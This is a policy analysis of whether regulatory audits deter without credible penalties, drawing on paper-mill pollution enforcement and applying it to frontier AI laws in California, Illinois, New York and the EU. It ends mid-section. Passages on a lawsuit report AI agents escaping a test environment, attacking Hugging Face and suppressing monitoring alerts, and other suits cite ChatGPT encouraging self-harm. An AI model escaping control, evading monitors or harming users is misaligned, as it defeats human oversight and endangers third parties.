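# Do audits and inspections deter without credible penalties? Evidence from regulation and its bearing on frontier AI

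## How inspections, audits and penalties are meant to change what firms do

Governments check on firms through factory inspections, outside audits of records and equipment, and laws that make firms measure and report their own conduct. These checks are usually backed by penalties, such as fines, orders to fix the problem or, in some industries, plant closures. Because checks and penalties normally come together, it is hard to tell how much either would do alone. The question now matters for artificial intelligence, where governments and companies are adopting outside audits of the most capable systems, often backed by small or untested penalties.

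For example, an inspector might find that a paper mill puts more pollution into the river than its permit allows, and record the violation. If no fine, order or court case follows, does the mill change what it does?

### One violation, from permit to fine

The US Clean Water Act prohibits discharging pollutants into the nation's waters without a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), or a state agency it authorises, writes the permit and sets a limit for each pollutant. A paper mill's permit usually limits biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), the amount of oxygen bacteria use as they break down the mill's waste in the water.

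The mill measures its own discharge and sends the results to the agency, commonly once a month. This is a form of monitoring, which means any outside check on a firm's conduct, including government inspections, third-party audits and required self-reports. According to GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2021), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, about 60,000 of the roughly 335,000 facilities with permits in fiscal year 2020 had to report their discharges. EPA's database automatically compares the reported amounts with the permit limits, so an agency can learn of an excess without sending anyone to the site.

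Even a small excess can lead to a penalty. The North Carolina Division of Water Resources issued a *Civil Penalty Assessment* to the paper mill in Canton after the mill's own figures showed that it had exceeded its limit for biochemical oxygen demand for one day. Officials wrote that such violations may damage the stream in ways that nobody can immediately quantify.

Inspectors look for problems that the reported figures leave out, such as neglected equipment or missing samples. According to GAO, EPA's guidance recommends a comprehensive visit to each major facility every two years and to smaller ones every five. Inspections and audits produce findings, and an audit finding is a conclusion that the firm has met or failed to meet a requirement, or that a risk is uncontrolled.

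The next step is often a letter. EPA's *What is a Notice of Violation (NOV) Letter?* describes a notice telling the recipient that EPA believes it has broken a rule. The notice includes instructions for coming into compliance and usually an offer to talk, but it is not a final determination that a violation occurred. Some agencies start with milder steps. Training material from CASQA (2016), California's association of stormwater professionals, puts a spoken warning and a staff letter before the notice of violation, and classes all three as informal.

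A firm cannot decline a formal order. In March 2025 EPA ordered the Rowlett Creek wastewater plant in Texas, which had exceeded its permit limits, to list the actions it had taken to correct the violations and to certify in writing that it now complied. AI Analytics' *NTMWD Administrative Order* reproduces the case summary. Such an order is a binding sanction, meaning a burden or restriction that a public authority can impose on a firm against its will. The most drastic sanctions rely on stop power, the legal authority to halt or cap an activity such as production or the release of a product.

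Regulators can impose fines with an order or separately. *EPA Enforcement*, by the lawyers Miller, Powers and colleagues, sorts the agency's tools under the Clean Water Act into administrative orders, civil suits and criminal prosecutions, and administrative orders can carry penalties without a judge. EPA's *Basic Information on Enforcement* explains that civil liability is strict, so a firm is liable for a violation whether or not it knew about it. Criminal cases require some degree of intent, and only they can lead to prison. Most cases never come close to trial because the agency tries to settle first, as EPA's *Fact Sheet* on civil enforcement describes.

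Penalties vary a great deal in size and can come long after the violations. The mill at Port Townsend, Washington, was fined $27,000 after it exceeded its permit 14 times in one winter and spilled some 800 gallons of untreated wastewater, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *PTPC fined for water quality violations*. The same agency fined Cosmo Specialty Fibers, a pulp mill, $677,325 in July 2025, for violations that staff had observed on site from July 2022 onwards (Washington Department of Ecology, 2025). Cosmo is an odd case, since the mill had stopped operating in 2022. But the NORPAC mill on the Columbia River also missed its limits for solids and organic matter 71 times between April 2020 and November 2021, and the agency announced a penalty in February 2022 (Washington Department of Ecology, 2022).

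A regulator can stop escalating a case at any stage. A local news report, *Paper mill logs new violation notice*, counted 15 notices of violation at the Canton mill from May 2021, more than one every two months. The latest concerned a toxicity test from March, and the state sent it in August, after the mill had stopped making paper. Forbearance is when a regulator knows of a violation but decides not to use an available sanction. It can be sensible, for example when the firm is already fixing the fault, but it can also teach firms to expect no penalty after a notice.

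### The expected penalty

Why would a mill spend money on cleaner water at all? The standard answer in economics treats the firm as a calculator of costs and benefits. Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review of the research for EPA, traces this model to the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, who applied it to crime and law enforcement around 1970. The firm weighs what it gains by polluting against what it expects to pay for it. The expected penalty is the chance of detection, times the chance that a detected violation is punished, times the cost of the punishment:

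*E* = *d* × *s* × *C*

Here *d* is the chance that the authority learns of the violation. It rises with the frequency of inspections, the quality of the tests and the honesty of the firm's own reports. *s* is the chance of punishment once the authority knows. It depends on the law and on the agency's budget, lawyers and willingness to fight cases, and forbearance lowers it. *C* is the total cost of the punishment to the firm, which may be much more than the fine if an order requires new equipment or stops production.

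If *B* is what the firm saves by breaking the rule, the model predicts a violation whenever *B* is larger than the expected penalty *E*. Because *E* is a product, it is zero if any factor is zero, so perfect detection with no chance of punishment gives the same expected penalty as no inspections at all. A fine that only takes back the firm's savings (*C* = *B*) is too small unless detection and punishment are both certain, because the firm expects to lose only *d* × *s* × *B*. EPA designs its penalties to recover the economic benefit of the violation and to add something for its seriousness. On this logic, the addition matters most where enforcement is patchy.

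Monitoring raises *d*. In water pollution, many violations show up in the mill's own reports, so *d* may already be high for the pollutants its permit covers. In that case, the weak factor is likely to be *s*.

Firms cannot observe *d* or *s* directly, so they estimate them from what they have seen the regulator do. Shimshack calls the resulting belief about the regulator's toughness its reputation. A sanction is credible if firms expect the regulator to use it when it finds a violation. A modest fine that the regulator imposes every time may therefore be credible when a large statutory maximum is not.

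Reputation also extends a penalty's effect to firms other than the one that pays it. Specific deterrence is the effect of an inspection or penalty on the firm that received it. General deterrence is the effect on other firms that learn of it. Some authors, however, use "general deterrence" for a firm's response to the threat of its own next inspection, which Shimshack counts as specific, so readers have to check the definition before comparing figures.

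The model is incomplete, as its users know. Shimshack fits pressure from investors, customers and neighbours into it fairly easily, as further costs of polluting. These are non-legal consequences, meaning costs that customers, insurers, investors, staff or peers impose without a court or regulator. Managers' knowledge and opinions of the rules are harder to fit in. For example, a manager who has never understood the permit is not weighing *B* against *E*.

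### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones is a poor test of whether inspections work, because regulators often visit the firms they suspect. EPA's *Clean Water Act (CWA) Compliance Monitoring* explains that inspectors may visit a large livestock operation after a complaint or tip, by random selection, or because the state's targeting method picked it. For oil facilities, a past spill is one of the triggers. Inspected firms are therefore likely to be worse than the rest to begin with, which can make inspections look useless or even harmful. Shimshack expects such comparisons to understate the true effect.

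A firm's record can also improve after enforcement for reasons unrelated to it. If a pipe bursts, the regulator arrives and the next quarter's figures are better, the mill might have mended the pipe anyway. When Washington Department of Ecology's *Port Townsend Paper fined $20,000 for water quality violations* (2025) announced a second fine for the Port Townsend mill, over two leaks early that year, a company vice-president said that staff had shut down the equipment and repaired the pipes as soon as they found the leaks. If that is right, the repairs came months before the fine and were not a result of it, though the earlier fine, or the prospect of this one, may have made staff act faster. One mill's record cannot settle that.

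Inspections also uncover existing violations, so the number recorded can rise with inspection effort even while the actual number falls. For example, an inspector who reviews a mill's neglected records might add a dozen violations to the database in one afternoon, though the mill's conduct has not changed. Studies that use measured discharges partly avoid this problem.

Data on discharges come mostly from the firms themselves. An early and influential study by Wesley Magat and Kip Viscusi, for example, followed 77 large American pulp and paper mills using the biochemical oxygen demand (BOD) figures that the mills reported. If a stricter regulator leads mills to under-report, such data will show lower discharges even if actual discharges have not changed. Shimshack describes a possible example from hazardous waste, where Sarah Stafford found that serious violations fell in states that spent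 more on environmental programmes, while record-keeping violations rose. Firms may have behaved better, or some may have stopped reporting what they did. The official data are also incomplete. GAO reported that only two of the 17 states in EPA's latest assessment met expectations for accurate and complete data, and that, according to EPA's estimate, about 70 percent of permitted facilities had data complete enough to track compliance.

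Random assignment removes the bias that arises when inspectors choose firms they already suspect. If a researcher draws lots to decide which mills inspectors visit, the visited and unvisited mills should be alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. If the visited mills later pollute less, by more than chance would explain, the visits are the likely cause. A good experiment also needs measurements that the firm does not control, because random assignment does not prevent false reports. Agencies have reason to resist such experiments, since they would rather send inspectors where they expect trouble. Still, *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (Alm and Shimshack, 2014), a survey covering pollution, workplace safety and tax, cites an experiment on third-party auditors and polluting firms in India.

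Where enforcement was not assigned at random, researchers compare each firm with itself over time. This removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as one mill being older or worse run than another. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward followed monthly discharges at 251 mills from 1990 to 2004 to see whether they fell when the state had fined some other mill in the preceding twelve months. They allowed for each plant's usual level, the season and trends that affected every plant in a given year. Using fines from the preceding year also helps to separate cause from effect, because this month's pollution cannot have caused an earlier fine.

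If a mill replaces its manager in the same month as an inspection, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Results can also depend on the statistical method. Shimshack notes that Dietrich Earnhart's studies of Kansas wastewater plants sometimes reached different conclusions from the same data. Surveys of managers avoid some of these problems but introduce others, especially when the regulator asks the questions and the company has reason to give answers the regulator will like.

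### Audits of AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are monitored more loosely than paper mills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders assessed them as of December 2025. The assessors included government bodies, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and private groups such as METR, a non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. OpenAI and Anthropic had also assessed each other's systems. Participation was voluntary. Most assessors could only query a model as an ordinary customer can, and they mostly examined what it could do or, increasingly, whether it tended to deceive. Few looked at how the company made its safety decisions. The typical assessment covered a single point in time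 and was done under a confidential contract, and the developer could influence its timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for stricter assessments with deep access to non-public information, which they concluded did not yet exist. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, which is a reason for some caution about the audits they propose, but less about their description of current practice. Developers have no equivalent of a permit limit that a database can check each month, and the laws that penalise them for failing in their duties are new.

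### Three views of what does the work

Scholars and policymakers disagree about how inspections, audits and penalties change a firm's conduct. One view is that penalties are necessary, because a finding without a credible sanction leaves the expected penalty at zero and the firm's incentives unchanged. Another is that inspections work by teaching and persuasion, since many firms break rules through ignorance or inattention and will correct a fault once someone competent points it out. A third is that buyers, insurers and investors can punish firms in the state's place, provided they learn what the auditors found and care enough to act on it.

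## What penalties stand behind audits of frontier AI developers in December 2026

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first US state to require frontier AI developers to hire outside auditors, but the requirement does not begin until January 2028. Until then, state laws on frontier AI mostly penalise developers over what they publish and report about themselves.

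The trigger for a penalty matters as much as its size. A law can punish a firm for failing to publish a document, report an incident or hire an auditor, or for failing to fix a fault that an auditor has found. If the law punishes only the first kind of failure, a firm can avoid penalties without fixing even the serious faults found in an audit.

The California and Illinois laws require a developer to write its own safety rules and follow them. Unlike a paper mill's permit, the laws themselves set no limits for an auditor to check against.

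### California: penalties for breaking your own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

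SB 53 does not require an audit. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk, and the report for each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used very few could apparently comply by reporting that.

Legislators had considered a stronger bill. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have required outside auditors, starting in 2030, to check developers against their own safety protocols. The committee wanted the delay to give a young auditing industry time to grow. A California Legislature analysis lists changes that weakened the bill before it passed. One cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another removed risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure, so that only confidential summaries go to the state.

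The penalty section is short. As Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) gives it, a large developer is liable for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it does any of four things:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
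- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the money.

Three of these triggers concern disclosure. The duty to comply with the framework comes closest to penalising a developer for not correcting a bad finding, but what it requires depends on what the developer wrote in the framework. Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. If the framework promises that no such model will go on sale without specified safeguards, and the company sells it without them, the company has broken the law. If the framework promises only to consider the results, the sale may be legal. SB 53 also lets the company change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

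This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break. Vagueness is discouraged somewhat because the framework is public and the law lists ten subjects it must cover, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for any of them.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives safety information that the public does not. Large developers send it a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual account of the incidents, anonymised and aggregated. The office cannot collect the penalty itself.

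The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack in which AI agents broke into another company's computers but injured nobody would usually not count on that ground. It might still count if it caused harm on the catastrophic scale, or if a model deceived its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Many serious failures could therefore occur without the state being entitled to a report within 15 days.

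Defenders of SB 53 emphasise disclosure over punishment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with a dozen co-authors, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Developers design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. The report concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so they have ties to both the developers and the state. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, also treats mandated transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

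That case is reasonable, but it mostly concerns one term of the expected penalty, *d*, the chance that the authority learns of a violation.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit, with the developer free to ignore the advice

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copies much of SB 53 and adds an audit requirement. Under the engrossed version, which the Senate sent to the House, a large developer must hire a third party every year from 2028 to check its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer may make auditors read documents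 on its premises and stop them from taking notes.

The auditor's report must assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" and the quality of its internal controls. It must also describe any material deviations, give the reasons for them and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General may therefore have to decide whether to sue using a report redacted by the potential defendant, though the developer must describe and justify the redactions and keep a full copy.

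The audit provisions do not require the developer to accept the auditor's recommendations. But deviating from the framework already breaches the developer's duty to comply with it, so an audit could give the Attorney General evidence of a violation, and a developer that left the deviation in place could be penalized. A finding that the framework itself is too weak would give the state much less to act on, because the audit measures compliance with what the developer promised.

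According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can enforce it. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, notes that private citizens cannot sue under the act. The higher maximum for repeat violations gives a developer some reason to correct a fault after a first penalty but adds little pressure before then.

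One provision of the engrossed bill resembles stop power. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid the fee. The ban depends on the filing, so a developer with a poor audit may continue if its file is complete.

Illinois also lets a developer comply by following a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A weaker federal standard should therefore not replace the state audit under this provision.

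### New York, the European Union and voluntary promises

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require an audit like the one in Illinois, as Latham & Watkins point out. Its maximum penalties are the same as those in Illinois, and the state has set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A proposed successor, RAISE Act 2.0, would add daily fines. Daily fines are better suited to uncorrected faults than a single capped fine, because the firm owes more for each day it delays. But they would have this effect on audit findings only if they accrued from the date of the finding, not just from a missed filing deadline.

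The European Union's AI Act comes closest to punishing a firm for failing to fix a problem found in an evaluation. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request. It can also impose fines for breaking the act's other rules on these models, withholding information, or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and is the only maximum described here that rises with a company's turnover. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

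Under that arrangement, unlike under the state laws, an outside finding can lead to an official demand, and ignoring the demand can lead to a sanction. It is still unclear whether the sanction is credible, since firms have had only a few months to see how the Commission uses it.

The White House Accord, which American AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. A signatory that ignored its auditor would break a promise but face no legal penalty under the accord. The FRONTIER Act and the bill from Senators Schatz and Warner are still pending, and Australia has announced a regulator. None of these currently allows officials to penalize a developer.

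| Regime | Who audits | Who sees the findings | Who can punish | Maximum penalty | Does it reach a bad finding left uncorrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | No required auditor | Public sees summaries; Office of Emergency Services receives confidential reports | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Only if the fault breaks the developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No required auditor | No audit report to see | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | No audit finding to enforce |
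| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Independent firm that the developer hires and pays | Public, Attorney General and emergency agency see a redacted report | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Only if the fault breaks the framework or another duty; recommendations do not bind |
| EU AI Act (fines since August 2026) | Commission or experts it appoints | Commission | Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the provider fails to take measures the Commission requests |
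| White House Accord (voluntary) | Outside auditor | Depends on the companies' commitments | Nobody | None | No |

### The allegations under SB 53

SB 53 had its first prominent public test in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a non-profit that watches the AI industry, accused OpenAI of breaking it at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini 2026, with Beatrice Nolan, in Fortune) describes the allegation. In May OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires, in which it said it would assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would then assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without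 publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its existing practices match particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older policy includes no assessment for loss of control, one of the four risks in the newer document.

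The dispute depends on what the framework commits OpenAI to do. If the company had to assign tiers and did not, it broke its own framework, and it is no defence that the law does not require tiers. The case is weaker if OpenAI assigned tiers and had promised only to assign them, not to publish them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, similarly told Fortune that companies choose the rules and must then follow through. The maximum penalty would be $3 million on the simplest count, which is one violation for each release.

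The Midas Project cannot collect any of that penalty. Its analysis is an outside group's allegation, and only the Attorney General can turn it into a penalty case. A watchdog can raise the expected penalty by making detection nearly certain, but the chance of punishment still depends on the Attorney General alone.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI, but over a different matter and under older laws. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and was foreseeable. It also alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment,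 missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and misled the public about its safeguards.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the section of its Civil Code on public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes a matching claim for each. The first covers allegedly misleading statements and unauthorised access to other people's systems, and the second treats unsafe development and testing as a nuisance to the community. Neither is a claim for SB 53's own penalty. An SB 53 breach could still matter to the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies, which is close to the conduct that SB 53 penalises, but a company's internal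 policies may go well beyond its published framework.

The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it proves, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which is less than the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. If the court instead counted each misled customer, the total could be far larger. IBTimes UK notes that the 80 incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

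The other remedies could matter more. The state wants OpenAI to return money or property acquired through unfair competition and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants an injunction, and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) presents a change in the company's practices as the aim of the suit. An injunction could require specific safeguards, and a company that omitted them would be defying a court. An American state could therefore force a developer to correct a known fault, even one that the developer's framework does not mention. However, this process is slow, and California sued after an attack on a third party, not after an audit.

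No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported the filing. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and to stronger safeguards. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can improve its controls after an attack and still be liable for its earlier conduct.

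The suit also shows how little a state may learn without the power to compel answers. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, in September according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) or in October according to IBTimes UK. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The state claims that, even with a subpoena, it does not know the full number of incidents, so it is doubtful that redacted audit reports alone would tell it enough.

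Some of the state's material still came from OpenAI. Besides the admission about lost control, Bonta cited the company's report that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers have probably noticed that a complaint can cite their voluntary disclosures. They might respond by fixing faults before anyone asks, or by writing less down. A legal duty to report limits how much they can leave unrecorded, but SB 53's duty covers only the narrow class of incidents it defines.

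On 12 November, a coalition of online safety and consumer advocates also sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The coalition cannot recover SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General can seek, so it must rely on other legal grounds. Its claims, like the state's, are allegations. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of self-harm. Those suits concern a product the public already uses, and an audit of catastrophic risk might not have looked for the faults they describe.

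## The case that monitoring works only when penalties follow

Most laws on frontier AI do not penalize developers for ignoring audit findings. How much that matters depends on why firms obey rules. If firms weigh only the expected penalty, as the economists' model assumes, inspections and audits change firms' conduct only by making punishment more likely. Shimshack (2014), in *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, describes environmental laws without monitoring and enforcement as "largely nonbinding guidance".

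### Why detection alone adds nothing

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. In his account, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs, so the law can change their conduct by changing the costs.

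Stigler (1974, first published 1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, measured the cost of offending by the expected penalty. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the field, use the same measure to work out how large a fine should be. Their basic answer is the harm divided by the chance that the offender pays. If a spill does $1 million of damage and one spill in five leads to a fine, the fine should be $5 million.

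Becker uses the chance of conviction, while the economist Heyes uses the chance of detection. Under Heyes's rule, a firm complies only if the cost of complying is no more than the chance of detection times the penalty. The two rules agree as long as the authority punishes every violation it detects. If it rarely does, Heyes's rule greatly overstates how well inspections deter violations.

In this invented example, a chemical company can save $10 million by leaving out a required treatment system. The regulator has a 50 percent chance of finding out and punishes 10 percent of the violations it finds. The punishment costs the company $30 million. The table shows what happens when the regulator raises the chance of detection, the chance of punishment, or the size of the penalty, one at a time.

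| Case | Chance of detection | Chance of punishment once detected | Expected penalty | Does the company violate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 10% | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Certain detection | 100% | 10% | $3 million | Yes |
| Certain punishment | 50% | 100% | $15 million | No |
| Certain detection, no punishment | 100% | 0% | $0 | Yes |

Better detection can at most double the expected penalty, because the regulator already finds half of the violations. Punishment has room to rise tenfold.

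At a 50 percent chance of detection, the company complies if the regulator punishes more than two thirds of the violations it finds. If detection is certain, punishing more than one third is enough. Earnhart and Friesen (2014) similarly argue in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* that raising the chance of a fine deters more when the fine is large.

Polinsky and Shavell explain that two kinds of mistake also weaken deterrence. Clearing guilty firms lowers the expected penalty for violating, and punishing innocent ones raises the expected penalty for complying, so firms save less by obeying the rule. Suppose a company is certain to face an investigation and a possible $30 million penalty. If investigators clear 20 percent of violators and punish 20 percent of compliant firms, a violator expects to pay $24 million and a compliant firm $6 million. Obeying the rule then saves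 the company $18 million, instead of the $30 million it would save if investigators made no mistakes. Auditors in a new field without settled tests will probably make both kinds of mistake.

Inspectors cost money, while a larger fine costs the state very little, so the model seems to imply that the state should use few inspections and enormous fines. Polinsky and Shavell reach that conclusion for offenders who are indifferent to risk, but not for those who dislike it. Stigler objected that extreme penalties remove any reason to limit an offence, since a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well take $5,000. He also distrusted agencies that measure themselves by activity. The Federal Trade Commission reported that in fiscal year 1966 it inspected 12,625 plants to check the labels on furs and textiles, and settled 213 cases. Stigler complained that no one can tell from such counts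 whether an agency is doing too much or too little.

### How firms guess what a regulator will do

The chemical company in the example knows that the regulator punishes 10 percent of the violations it finds. Real firms can judge this only from their regulator's reputation. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) describes how that reputation forms among paper mills, building on work about crime by the economist Raaj Sah. A mill watches how its own regulator treats other mills. It raises its estimate of what a violation would cost when the regulator fines one of them, and lowers it when several violations go unpunished. It also learns from how the regulator responds to its own violations.

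Mills give recent cases more weight than old ones because the regulator may have changed. It may have a new director, or a weak local economy may have made politicians less keen on fines. Stigler pointed out that legislators can vary an agency's budget more easily than they can amend a statute, so enforcement can weaken while the law stays the same. A fine therefore deters less over time even if the regulator stays just as strict, because the mills cannot be sure that it has.

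A simple rule, again invented, illustrates this. Suppose the chemical company initially estimates a 10 percent chance of punishment. After each case it hears about, it moves that estimate a fifth of the way towards 100 percent if the regulator punished the violator, or a fifth of the way towards zero if it did not. One punishment raises the estimate to 28 percent, and three unpunished violations then lower it to about 14 percent. The expected penalty rises from $1.5 million to $4.2 million, then falls to about $2.2 million, although neither the law nor the frequency of inspections has changed.

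Shimshack and Ward studied 217 large American mills. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills recorded 423 violations of the limits on two common pollutants, and regulators imposed only 24 fines. Fifteen of the 23 regulatory authorities imposed none, so mills under those authorities had nine years of evidence that exceeding the limits would not lead to a fine. When regulators did fine a mill, the effect on other mills was less than half as large in the second year as in the first.

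### Why a higher fine may reduce inspections instead of violations

In Becker's model, an offender faces a fixed chance of conviction. Around 1990 the political scientist George Tsebelis objected that police and regulators make choices too, based on what they expect offenders to do. He analysed the problem as a game between the two sides, now usually called the inspection game.

Suppose the chemical company still gains $10 million from violating, but the regulator now catches and punishes every violator it investigates, which costs the company $30 million. An investigation costs the regulator $100,000, and catching a violator is worth $1 million to the regulator, in public benefit or in credit with the legislature. If the regulator always investigated, the company would always comply and the investigations would be a waste. If it never investigated, the company would always violate.

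The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably. The regulator investigates a third of the time, because a one-in-three chance of losing $30 million exactly offsets the $10 million the company gains from a violation. The company violates a tenth of the time, because a one-in-ten chance of catching a violation, worth $1 million to the regulator, exactly covers the cost of an investigation.

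If the penalty doubled to $60 million and the regulator kept investigating as often as before, the company would stop violating. But the regulator would then find nothing and cut back. Once it investigated only a sixth of the time, violating would be worth the risk again. The company would still violate a tenth of the time, because that rate depends on the regulator's costs and rewards, not on the penalty. To reduce violations, the legislature would have to make investigations cheaper or make successful ones more valuable to the regulator.

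This result holds only if the regulator cannot commit in advance to how often it inspects. An agency that sticks to a published schedule, such as a visit to every large plant every two years, does not inspect less when violations fall, so a higher fine deters as Becker predicted. The result also fails if the agency keeps the fines it collects, because a larger fine then makes each violation it catches more valuable to it. Tsebelis's argument fits best where a prosecutor picks cases one at a time.

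### Harrington's puzzle

Firms seem to obey rules more often than the expected penalty would justify. This is now the best-known puzzle for the view that compliance depends on penalties, and the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain it in 1988. *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper, breaks the puzzle into three observations about the EPA and the firms it regulates. The agency rarely pursues the violations it sees, and the penalty a pursued violator can expect is small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms comply a significant part of the time.

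The paper mills fit this pattern. More than half never exceeded their limits in nine years, although only about one violation in 18 led to a fine. The limits may have been easy for many mills to meet, since average discharges were about 35 percent of what the permits allowed. But a mill trying only to avoid fines would have had little reason to stay so far below its limit, unless cleaner production cost it almost nothing or it wanted a wide margin for accidents.

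Harrington kept the calculating firm and changed the regulator, which in his model treats firms differently according to their record. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea in a laboratory, and their numbers show how it works. Complying costs a firm 200 in each round. The regulator sorts firms into two groups:

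- In the lenient group, a firm faces a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 for a violation. A firm caught violating moves to the strict group.
- In the strict group, the chance of inspection is 50 percent and the fine is 300. A firm that passes an inspection has a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group.

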